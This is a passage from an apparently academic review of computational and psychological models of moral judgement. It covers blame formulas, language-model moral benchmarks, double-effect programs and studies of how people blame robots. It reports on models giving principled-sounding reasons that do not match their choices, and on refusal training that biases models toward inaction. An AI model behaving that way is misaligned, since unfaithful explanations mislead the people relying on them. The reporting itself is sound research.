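The assumption that people's choices reveal their values also needs checking. In the team game, players reported how happy they were with the result, and the strategies they used most often did not clearly make them happier. Hammond and Belle suggest that players had too few rounds to learn what worked, described their strategies inaccurately, or had little influence on the result. People facing a real moral decision may have even less practice, so a program that learned values from their choices could record habit or confusion as something they care about.

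### Where human blame departs from the formulas

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner calculate blameworthiness from probabilities before the act, so what happens afterwards can't change it. A gardener who picks the fertiliser with a 30% chance of working over the one with a 70% chance raises the chance of failure by 0.4, whether or not the other fertiliser would have worked. Gerstenberg's participants, however, blamed the gardener more if the other fertiliser would have worked. Hal and Peter took the same risk by driving drunk, so they have the same blameworthiness for a death, although only Peter killed anyone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation as a separate part of moral responsibility, which does distinguish the two men, but they don't specify how to combine it with blameworthiness and intention.

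A different problem arises when a backup could have produced the same outcome. Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died whatever Jones did, so Jones's blameworthiness is 0, even though he intended and caused the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, and add that such certainty is unrealistic. But if Black had a 95% chance of success, Jones's blameworthiness would still be only 0.05. Calculating blameworthiness from Jones's own beliefs would solve the problem here, because he didn't know about Black. It wouldn't help if he had known of Black's plan, and people would probably still blame him in that case.

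Blame is even harder to measure in groups. Suppose ten fishermen all overfish, and the stock collapses if more than two do. If each correctly believes there is a 2% chance that his own restraint would save the fish, each has a blameworthiness of at most 0.02. But the ten together could certainly have saved the fish, so the group, treated as a single agent, has a blameworthiness of 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility could help to divide the group's blame. Seven others would have had to stop before one man's choice became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/8. This is close to the seemingly intuitive equal share of 1/10, but it ignores what each man expected. Researchers could test both measures by asking people how much they blame each fisherman and the whole group, while varying the number of boats and what the men believed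 about one another.

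## What language models reproduce of human moral judgement

A language model can produce a moral rating from the text of a story alone, even though nobody has programmed a moral rule into it. Halpern's formulas, by contrast, require someone to write equations for each case, and Mikhail's rules require a finished act tree.

### Predicting ratings without a rule

A language model often contains billions of adjustable numbers. During training it repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and a procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the correct word slightly more probable. In much of this text, people blame, excuse or advise each other. Suppose a post begins "He left the dog in a hot car for two hours, which was". Even without a rule about animals or cars, a model will predict the next word better if its numbers capture that heat endangers dogs and that readers condemn such neglect.

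Developers can then train the model further on descriptions of acts paired with people's verdicts. The best-known early example is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgements. A user typed in a short description and received a verdict such as "it's bad". Its makers, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), later published a journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

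Delphi could take some account of context. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi called ignoring a phone call from one's boss bad, even "during workdays", but justifiable "if I'm in a meeting". Many everyday descriptions have an obvious verdict, which makes the 90% in the headline less impressive. If four in five were obvious, a system that got those right and guessed the rest would also reach 90%.

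Delphi often made strange mistakes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that it struggled with unlawful acts, and wrote that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors soon found ways to make it produce racist and sexist verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Delphi did not show which examples lay behind a verdict, so it was hard to tell which ones had caused a mistake. SIROCCO, which also relied on past judgements, showed its users which earlier cases it had matched.

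### Moral concepts inside the models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of moral concepts inside 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The study used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

As a model reads a story, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Yu and colleagues found a "care" direction by averaging these lists over stories about care and subtracting the average for other stories. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about care lay further in that direction than other posts. Finally, they added the direction to a model's internal numbers while it was answering to see whether this changed its answers.

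The models separated the five moral foundations in a way that matched human labels. This structure was present once the models had learned to predict text, and later training altered only parts of it. Adding a direction to the models' activations changed their answers predictably, so the models were using this information as well as storing it.

However, the foundations partly correspond to different topics. A post about betraying a friend uses different words from one about disobeying a teacher, and a model could separate the two without representing anything like an act tree. Ned's and Oscar's stories would be a harder test, because they share nearly all their words and differ in whether the plan needs the man's body. Yu and colleagues also see the separation as support for theories with several moral foundations over theories that reduce morality to harm. The separation is clearer evidence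 about how people write than about how their minds work, since people might describe one underlying concern in five sets of words.

### Tests built from psychology experiments

To test language models, Allen Nie and colleagues collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers for MoCa (2023) and recorded which factors each story varied, such as whether the harm was avoidable. Newer models, up to GPT-4, agreed with people more often overall, but still weighted the factors differently from people. A model that matches people's judgements on one set of stories may therefore not match them on another.

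*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) presents OffTheRails, a benchmark that varies whether a harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable, and whether the agent acts or fails to act. GPT-4 filled in story templates to produce 50 scenarios with eight versions each. In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which will temporarily deprive residents of it. In the unavoidable version, the city would close the park anyway. In the omission version, a colleague plans the renovation and Noor doesn't stop her.

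One hundred people judged 80 of these stories. The table shows the estimated effect of each factor on their ratings.

| Comparison | Effect on permissibility | Effect on perceived intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means rather than side effect | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| Avoidable rather than unavoidable | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Act rather than omission | +0.08 | +0.03 |

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both from 2023, also showed the first two patterns. For the third result, the paper's text reports no clear effect of acting rather than omitting, but the interval around its estimate for permissibility (0.02 to 0.15) excludes zero. If anything, people found harmful acts slightly more acceptable than omissions, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. The researchers suggest that failing to stop a colleague may differ from letting nature take its course.

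The models' answers about intention were less informative because they were often neutral or the lowest possible rating, which left little variation to compare with people's answers. The correlation between the two models was 0.63 for permissibility but only 0.30 for intention.

The stories also state some of the causal structure outright. Noor's includes the phrase "as a means to", so neither people nor models have to work out the structure. The label may also be wrong. The builders may need an empty park, but they don't need the residents to be disappointed, so the disappointment is a side effect by the deletion test. GPT-4 couldn't reliably keep means and side effects apart when it had to write both versions of a scenario together, so it may have responded more to the phrase than to the structure the phrase describes.

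### Omission bias and the word "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found a much larger effect of omission. They compared models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models' answers were more altruistic than people's when self-interest conflicted with the common good. The models also had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing when a rule conflicted with a better outcome.

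A second study showed that most of the models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Someone could therefore get opposite advice by asking "Should I act?" and "Should I hold back?" Researchers can separate the two biases by asking both. Let n be the bias towards "no" and o the bias towards omission:

P(no to "Should I act?") = 0.5 + n + o

P(no to "Should I hold back?") = 0.5 + n − o

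Suppose a model answers "no" 90% of the time to the first question and 60% of the time to the second. Then n is 0.25 and o is 0.15. Researchers who asked only the first question would attribute the whole 40-point excess over 50% to omission bias, although 25 of those points come from the model's bias toward answering "no".

Cheung and colleagues replicated both biases with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases. This is plausible, since developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and refusing usually means saying "no" and doing nothing. If so, these biases reflect how companies train chatbots more than the moral judgements in ordinary text.

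### Letting a cognitive model give the verdict

A language model can also supply the facts that a theory of moral judgement needs. Zhijing Jin, Sydney Levine and colleagues took a step towards this in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022). Their test set, MoralExceptQA, is about when people may break a rule, and includes cases like those in the queue-jumping studies. Their prompting method, MoralCoT, had the model InstructGPT answer a series of questions before giving a verdict. These included whether the act breaks a rule, what the rule is for, and who would be better or worse off.

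MoralCoT scored about six points higher than existing language models on F1, a scale from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a category's cases that a model finds with the share of its assignments to that category that are correct. MoralCoT's questions come from contractualist theory, so the improvement is some evidence that the theory identifies useful facts. But the language model still combines its answers itself, and nobody can read off how much weight each one gets.

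Joseph Kwon and colleagues used a cognitive model for that last step. In their neuro-symbolic approach, a language model (the "neuro", or neural network, part) reads the story and estimates morally relevant features, such as how much an act would harm others. A small, readable model (the "symbolic" part) then uses an explicit formula to convert the features into a verdict. They reported an F1 score 20 points above the previous best on MoralExceptQA.

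If a customer at a deli asks for a spoon, the language model might estimate a delay of ten seconds and a large benefit to the customer, and the formula would weigh one against the other. If the verdict is wrong, a researcher can check whether the estimates or the weights caused the error. ProEthica divides the work in a similar way, but there a person makes the decision instead of a formula. For a fair comparison with MoralCoT, both methods would also need to learn from the same human verdicts.

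The approach partly addresses the complaint that people have to code cases by hand before a cognitive model can run, but the language model's estimates may already reflect a moral judgement. A language model that has learned that people disapprove of queue-jumping might overestimate the harm it does, and the formula would then classify the act as wrong for an apparently good reason. One could test this by having the language model estimate the length of the delay from a description that omits the queue and the rule.

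### Larger models and Moral Machine preferences

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) asked whether larger models come closer to human preferences. He tested 75 model configurations, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek, that ranged from 270 million to 1 trillion parameters. About 95% of the configurations came out in 2024 or 2025. Each judged up to 10,000 self-driving car dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine experiment.

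The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as age, species and the number of lives at stake. For each factor, Takemoto measured how much changing it changed the model's probability of sparing a group. He then compared these nine effects (m) with the human ones (h):

D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

The distance D from human preferences fell as model size S increased, roughly in proportion to S^−0.10. Making a model ten times as large would therefore reduce the distance by about 21%, and halving it would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50), so two models of the same size could still differ considerably.

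Some of the models wrote out extended reasoning before answering. Takemoto estimates that this would reduce the distance between a model's judgements and people's by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters, by 9% for one with 100 billion, and not at all for one with 1,000 billion. Release date made no detectable difference once he had accounted for size, though nearly all the models came from the same two years. He had to rely on published guesses for the sizes of proprietary models.

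Models that make different kinds of error can also have the same distance D. A model that is off by 0.3 on one factor gets the same D as a model that is off by 0.1 on all nine, although badly underrating human lives relative to pets seems worse than making nine small errors. D also doesn't distinguish a preference that is too strong from one that is too weak.

Takemoto argues that models can't have memorised his dilemmas, because he generated them by combining factors at random. However, newspapers and academic papers have described the Moral Machine findings many times, and a model that had learned a short summary of them could apply it to any new combination. Larger models are better at storing such facts. Researchers could rule out this explanation by testing models on preferences that nobody had published before the models' training ended.

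### Context that matters and context that shouldn't

Most people would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger, but many might do it for their own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether language models respond to such changes in context. They took 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule and varied them by stressing the benefits of breaking it, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family.

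The researchers tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and GPT-4o mini (2024). In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 usually kept to the rule. The added details made nearly all of them more willing to break it, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, benefits had the largest effect on the models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, relationships had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and benefits (8.3).

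The table shows how often several models agreed with people on the original dilemmas, and how strongly changes in the models' answers correlated with changes in people's.

| Model | Agreement on original dilemmas | Benefits | Suffering | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
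| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes agreed with people least often on the original dilemmas, but its answers changed most like theirs when the details stressed benefits or suffering. This suggests a model can match people's verdicts without responding to the same facts, as MoCa also found. But the individual correlations are uncertain. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance. If the participants were divided evenly among the versions, about 33 people judged each one, so the human shift for any one dilemma has a standard error of up to 12 points, as large as the average shifts. Even a perfect model of human judgement could not correlate very highly with such noisy data.

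Language models' moral judgements can shift with details that should make little difference, such as the narrator's feelings. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a feeling to the narrator's description of an act, such as "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". They tested seven models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash from late 2025. Positive feelings generally made ratings more lenient, by up to 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and negative ones generally made them harsher, by up to 1.15 points. The effect was largest in Qwen3-8B, a small model, and much weaker in the two newest. Human raters showed no such systematic shift.

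Mood is sometimes relevant to moral judgement. Remorse is evidence of a person's attitude to what she is doing, which in the path model of blame could reasonably affect how an observer sees her reasons. Joy at buying a puppy is much weaker evidence of that attitude. Saim and Jiang nonetheless call it paradoxical that remorse made acts more acceptable to the models. Sensitivity to mood was much weaker in the newest models tested, so it may be weaker still in models released in 2026, which these studies did not include.

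### Stated reasons and actual choices

Language models usually explain their verdicts fluently. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked whether those explanations fit the models' choices. They gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, and collected more than 600 responses. Other language models then assigned each response to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason from punishment and self-interest, those at the middle stages from social expectations and rules, and those at the highest from abstract principles.

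The models gave reasons based on abstract principles in 86% of responses, compared with about 20% for human adults. Even the smallest model did so most of the time. Most models' explanations broadly fitted their choices, but a few models, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage explanations for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling" and suspect that training has taught the models to sound principled without changing how they choose.

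The evidence for decoupling is weak, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, so a choice alone has no stage. In one of the dilemmas, Heinz can steal a drug to save his dying wife. He might steal it because he would be lonely without her, which is a low-stage reason, or because he thinks a life matters more than property, which is a high-stage one. No human raters checked the classifications, and the language models that made them may favour the same principled vocabulary. The paper also gives two conflicting ranges for how far individual models diverge from people.

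People often can't explain their own judgements about trolley dilemmas, so a gap between models' reasons and choices wouldn't make them unlike people. A better test of a model's explanation would change the fact it cites. If a model refuses to push the man "because he hasn't consented", a researcher could add that he has. If the model still refuses and gives a new reason, the lack of consent probably didn't determine its first answer.

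### From matching verdicts to moral competence

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. A system performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it also produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Chomsky uses "competence" in a different sense.

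The difference matters most in unfamiliar cases. Suppose two systems both advise against an operation, one because the patient has refused it and the other because it has learned that stories about reckless surgeons end badly. They will disagree about a careful surgeon who operates despite a refusal. UAB, the university of one of the roadmap's authors, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision for which people would need evidence of competence.

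Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, designed to expose a system that gets the right answer for the wrong reason, and confirmatory tests, designed to find positive evidence that a system uses the right considerations. They add that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, and that a system with users around the world must deal with reasonable disagreement about morality. Matching the average answer of one population is therefore not enough.

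Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 75% compared the answers with a reference standard, such as a majority vote. Only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. By the researchers' count, only one gave a model raw information and left it to find the morally relevant details. In the rest, whoever wrote the story had already picked out those details.

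*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2025) tested this missing skill by comparing six leading models with professional philosophers and people without training in ethics. On standard stories, the models generally did better than the untrained people at tasks such as identifying relevant facts and giving reasons. Nearly every sentence in these stories matters, so a model can score well by commenting on all of them. The researchers then wrote new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than the untrained people.

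*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) grades the reasoning itself, including whether models can handle different moral views. It has 1,000 scenarios, each with a list of points that experts think a good answer should include or avoid. For example, a model might earn credit for mentioning who could be hurt if a friend's secret came out. Larger models didn't reliably do better, which contrasts with Takemoto's results and suggests that closeness to average preferences is separate from quality of reasoning. But this method can only assess what a model writes, and a model could mention the right considerations without using them to reach its verdict.

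### Language models as models of human cognition

A language model can predict people's verdicts on almost any story, which no theory of moral judgement can do. Psychologists could use one to find the cases where a simple theory goes wrong, as Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths did with their neural network on the Moral Machine data. They can also change a model's internal numbers, as Yu and colleagues did, in ways that would be impossible or unethical with people.

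Language models also bear on the argument that some moral rules must be innate. Nobody built a moral grammar into GPT-4 or Claude 2.1, yet both rated harm as a means less permissible than harm as a side effect. This suggests that the distinction can be learned from people's language. It doesn't show that children learn it that way, because these models read far more text than any child hears, probably including philosophers' explanations of double effect. A stronger test would use a model trained on about as much language as a child hears, with all discussion of trolley problems removed.

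The main objection is that models and people can give the same answers through different processes. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, make this point about reasoning over other people's beliefs, and their method could also help study moral judgement. People and models played a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 (2025) earned an average of 18.5 points per round, far fewer than people. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's move first, it earned 27.8, about the same as people.

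The researchers then fitted several cognitive models to the sequence of choices to see which process best explained them. People's choices fitted a model in which players anticipate how their moves will influence the employer. Psychologists could do the same with moral dilemmas, for instance by fitting the CNI model to a language model's answers. People and a language model could have the same preference for inaction for different reasons, if distraction makes people more inclined to do nothing and chatbot training has that effect on the model.

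Language models may also match the average person without resembling any individual. In the fishing experiments, for example, some people's verdicts depended on how many others wanted the new hook, while other people's never changed. A language model that gave every story a moderately higher or lower rating could reproduce the averages perfectly without reproducing these two groups. OffTheRails treated 20 answers from GPT-4 as 20 simulated participants, but all 20 came from one system with one set of learned values. To test whether such answers can stand in for a sample of people, researchers would have to give each simulated participant a series of dilemmas and check whether the same groups appear.

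## Using these models to build machines that make moral judgements

A program that predicts people's verdicts may still be unable to explain a verdict or act on it. In an interview with Brown University (2014), Malle describes a cancer patient who begs a medical robot for more morphine while the supervising doctor can't be reached. A program trained on people's answers might predict that most would approve of giving it. The hospital would also want to know the reasons for that verdict, and a robot that gave the morphine would have to check the dose and notice if the patient's breathing slowed.

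| What the machine does | What it has to get right | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a verdict | The answer people would give | It relies on wording that happens to go with that answer |
| Gives its reasons | The facts that actually produced its verdict | It offers a good reason that it never used |
| Acts on its reasons | The situation, its options and their effects | It reasons well about a situation it has misread |

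*Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, 2026) criticises existing tests for rarely stating which ability they measure. It also says that research on ethical machines relies on toy examples and has concentrated on dilemmas, while most people want to know about more basic competence, such as whether a household robot will interrupt its task to stop a child falling down the stairs.

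### The components of moral competence

In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), Malle and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist who builds robots at Tufts University, list four components of moral competence: a system of norms with the language to discuss them, moral cognition and affect, moral decision and action, and moral communication. Their later work counts moral vocabulary separately, making five. Researchers have worked on all five, but mostly one at a time.

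*Vocabulary* covers the words and concepts for norms, violations and responses to violations. John Voiklis, Corey Cusimano and Malle (2014) mapped the words people use to criticise each other, from mild to severe. Language models now use these words fluently, so a robot's builders no longer have to supply them one by one. But recognising negligence through a camera is harder than using the word "negligent" correctly.

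*Norms* are harder because there are so many of them and they change with the setting. In *Learning How to Behave* (2019), Malle and Scheutz consider it impossible to program them all in advance, so they want robots to learn them. Vasanth Sarathy and colleagues (2017) developed a method that learns norms from examples and stores each one with an interval instead of a single number. After many consistent examples, a robot might give "be quiet in the library" an interval of 0.85 to 0.95. After a few conflicting ones, the interval might be 0.3 to 0.9, a wide range that indicates the robot needs more evidence. In other experiments, people teach a robot norms by instructing it or evaluating what it does.

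*Moral cognition* means judging whether someone has violated a norm and how much they are to blame. The path model describes this process in people, but a robot that followed it would have to infer causes, intentions and obligations from what it sees. Most existing programs instead judge the machine's own options, which a person has already described.

Programs that apply moral principles belong under *decision and action*. Scheutz and Malle argue that robots need explicit mechanisms for making moral decisions, because most have only implicit protections, such as avoiding collisions or following orders. In a 2015 demonstration by Gordon Briggs and Scheutz, a small robot refused an order to walk off the edge of a table until the person promised to catch it. The robot checked the order against its information about the danger, and the promise changed the result.

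*Communication* includes criticising other people's violations and justifying or apologising for one's own. Researchers have tested this mainly by showing people written stories about robots, so they know more about how people react to a robot's justification than about how to build a robot that produces a true one.

In 2019, Malle and Scheutz wrote that current robots had "at best rudimentary moral competence". Language models have since greatly improved machines' moral vocabulary and communication. It is less clear how much they have improved machines' systems of norms, moral judgement and moral action, and a machine that talks well about norms could easily seem more competent than it is.

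### A program that applies double effect

*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys programs that implement moral theories, including several versions of double effect. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), by Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel, is one of the easiest to follow. It uses causal models like Halpern's. For each scenario, a coder lists the possible acts, their consequences, an equation for each consequence, a value for each act and consequence, and what the agent intends by each act.

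This is one way to code the Bystander case, with every variable either true or false:

trolley hits the man = agent throws the switch

man dies = trolley hits the man

five die = not (agent throws the switch)

In the Footbridge case, the push replaces the switch, and the last equation changes, because the five now survive only if the trolley hits the man:

five die = not (trolley hits the man)

Suppose that the man's death has a value of −1 and the survival of the five +5, that the acts themselves have a value of 0, and that the agent intends only to save the five. HERA's version of double effect permits an act if it meets four conditions:

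1. The act itself is not bad.
2. The agent intends something good and nothing bad.
3. No bad consequence is a cause of a good one.
4. The values of all the consequences add up to more than 0.

To check the third condition, the program sets each bad consequence to false, leaves the agent's act as it is and solves the equations again. If a good consequence disappears, the bad one was a means to it. In the Bystander case, the five people still survive when the program sets the man's death to false, so the condition holds.

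In the Footbridge case, the result depends on the value that the coder gives the collision.

| Condition | Bystander | Footbridge, collision worth 0 | Footbridge, collision worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act not bad in itself | Met | Met | Met |
| Intends good and nothing bad | Met | Met | Met |
| No bad consequence causes a good one | Met | Met | Not met |
| Total value | +4 | +4 | +3 |
| Verdict | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |

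If the collision is coded as neutral, the only bad consequence is the death. Cancelling the death alone leaves the trolley stopped and the five alive, so the program permits the push. If the collision is coded as bad in itself, cancelling it means the five die, so the program forbids the push. Giving the collision the same value of −1 in the Bystander case doesn't change the verdict there, because the five's survival doesn't depend on it. The coder has to decide whether the collision is bad in itself, which is the problem of closeness again.

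HERA can apply other principles to the same file. A utilitarian principle would permit the push however the coder treats the collision, since five lives still outweigh one. Users can therefore see whether two principles disagree about a case and which condition causes the disagreement. HERA can also accurately report which condition an act failed, because it used that condition to reach its verdict.

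Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord (2017) implemented double effect in a richer logic that can represent what an agent knows, believes and intends at each moment. Their program approves an act only if it can prove that the act meets every condition. In simulated trolley scenarios, it permits throwing the switch and forbids pushing the man. The researchers suggest that engineers could use it to build a new system or to check the decisions of an existing one. Checking an existing system seems more practical, but it requires finding out what that system intends, which is an unsolved problem for neural networks.

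### Logic programs and the work left to people

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya use logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and if-then rules and the computer works out what follows. Their program treats each possible act as a hypothesis and derives its consequences. It then removes any act that breaks a constraint, such as a ban on intentional killing, and chooses among the rest using a preference, such as one for fewer deaths.

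In an early version from 2007, the rules labelled each killing as intentional or not. With these labels, the program could give the usual verdicts on the trolley cases, but it did not work out for itself which killings were intentional. Later work by the same authors replaces the label with a counterfactual question: would the five still have lived if the man had not died? This is close to HERA's third condition and has the same difficulty with the collision.

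Pereira and Saptawijaya also model the doctrine of triple effect, proposed by the philosopher Frances Kamm. It distinguishes acting in order to cause a harm from acting because the harm will occur. On Kamm's view, the agent in the looping-track case turns the trolley to remove the first threat to the five. She does so because she knows that the man's body will stop the trolley from coming round, but she need not be aiming to hit him. Triple effect therefore permits her act, which double effect forbids. The judgement of the 56% who accepted Ned's act matches triple effect, although this doesn't show that they reason as Kamm does.

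The programs differ in what they can express, but all of them, much like Mikhail's rules, need a person to supply the events, their causes, their values and the available alternatives. A language model could draft much of this, as it does in ProEthica. The reviewer should probably check the values first, because changing one value in the Footbridge table reversed the verdict while every step of the reasoning stayed correct.

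### A robot and a repairman in the same mine

Even if a machine applies a principle perfectly, people may not judge it as they would judge a person. Malle and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a mining version of the Bystander case, in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Four miners are on a runaway train that will crash into a wall and kill them. The decision-maker can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Some participants read that the decision-maker was a repairman, and others read that it was an advanced repair robot.

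According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the human, and far fewer called it wrong when the robot did it. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting. *Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) found the same asymmetry in blame in three more studies. Participants seemed to be picturing a mechanical robot, not a humanlike one.

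Other researchers got different results. Takanori Komatsu found that the type of agent did not affect how wrong people judged an action to be. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which people found an AI's action in the trolley dilemma less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's, the opposite of the 2015 pattern. They saw no difference between the two in the footbridge dilemma.

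Earlier results conflicted, so a large replication was needed. *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with 7,670 participants. The studies varied the structure of the dilemma, the information the story emphasised and whether participants were American or Japanese. People had broadly similar views about what humans and robots should do. But across the studies, they blamed a human less than a robot for refusing to sacrifice one person for the good of several.

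Perhaps people can imagine how hard it would be to kill someone, and so excuse a person who couldn't do it, but don't extend this sympathy to a robot. The researchers tested this idea and describe their evidence as mixed. People often conclude from the 2015 experiments that robots should be utilitarian, but the 2025 paper supports a narrower claim.

### When people see the engineers

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) used the mining dilemma to test whether people's judgements change when the story mentions who programmed the robot. They assigned 1,002 American adults to four versions of the story and registered their main analyses in advance.

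| Whose decision participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The agent should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot alike, but were stricter when the story mentioned engineers. Chen and Xie conclude that designers must choose among three standards: how a person should act, how a machine should act, and how a person should program a machine to act. A stricter standard for programming would make sense, because someone who programs a rule has time to think and decides for every future case at once.

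The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With about 250 people in each group, a difference of eight points could arise by chance, so the identical 71.1% figures don't rule out a modest difference between robot and repairman. The comparisons with the engineers are borderline for permissibility (p = 0.053 against the robot and 0.050 against the repairman) and stronger for what the agent should do, at least against the robot (p = 0.001). It is also unclear why people judged the programmed robot so differently from the plain one. Every robot has programmers, so the sentence about engineers added almost no information. It may have made people think about who would be responsible, or imagine a company deciding in advance to let a worker die.

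A robot that gives advice faces a similar choice of standards. *I Need Your Advice…* (2021) points out that a robot advising a human co-worker in a trolley dilemma could recommend inaction, which often brings the human less blame, or action, which people would normally expect of the robot itself.

### Drones, rescues and medicine

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys about a decision to strike a terrorist compound. Launching the missile puts a child at risk, while cancelling the strike risks a terrorist attack. The decision-maker is part of a chain of command and is either an AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot.

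Only 72% of participants were comfortable judging the AI morally, and only 51% were comfortable judging the drone. Among those who were, more than 80% said that the agent should launch the strike, whether it was human or artificial. The norms were again similar for humans and machines, but blame differed. Malle and colleagues attribute this difference to the military command structure. A pilot can point to the commanders who approved the strike, while people less readily see a machine as part of that structure. The results describe only people willing to judge a machine, who are only part of the public.

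Outside the military, the pattern depends heavily on the decision:

- *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites a set of more than 80 experiments whose authors concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions.
- *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people about an accident at which the agent can rescue either one innocent victim or the two people who caused it. People thought better of a robot for saving the innocent one, although saving two would have the better outcome.
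- According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, yet they allow both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that would violate the patient's autonomy.
- *Humans, machines, and double standards?* reviews road-accident dilemmas, in which several studies found that people want humans and machines to make similar choices.

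In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found that people are generally reluctant to let machines make driving, legal, medical and military decisions, partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. The nursing results show that this can't be the whole explanation, since a machine has the same mind whether it forces medication on a patient or refuses to.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found no double standard when a human and a machine act together. People blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. So a company could reduce the blame it receives by presenting its machine as the one that decided, a possibility the dilemmas don't cover.

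### Whether a machine's reasons reduce blame

If people blame the drone pilot less because they can think of a justification, a machine might reduce blame by giving one. Malle and Elizabeth Phillips reported in a 2023 preprint that a robot's justifications reduced people's moral criticism and preserved their trust, while its explanations did not. A justification gives a reason why the act was right, such as "I stopped because the child would have been hit", while an explanation might only describe how the act came about. In 2025, Phillips and Malle reported that justifications can repair trust even when people disagree with the robot's moral decision.

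The way a robot presents its decision can also affect how much people blame it. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* describes a study in which a robot explained what it had done in a trolley dilemma and appeared either certain or uncertain. Participants who didn't know the dilemma blamed the uncertain robot more. People apparently don't reward a robot for admitting doubt, which gives developers an incentive to build machines that sound more certain than they should.

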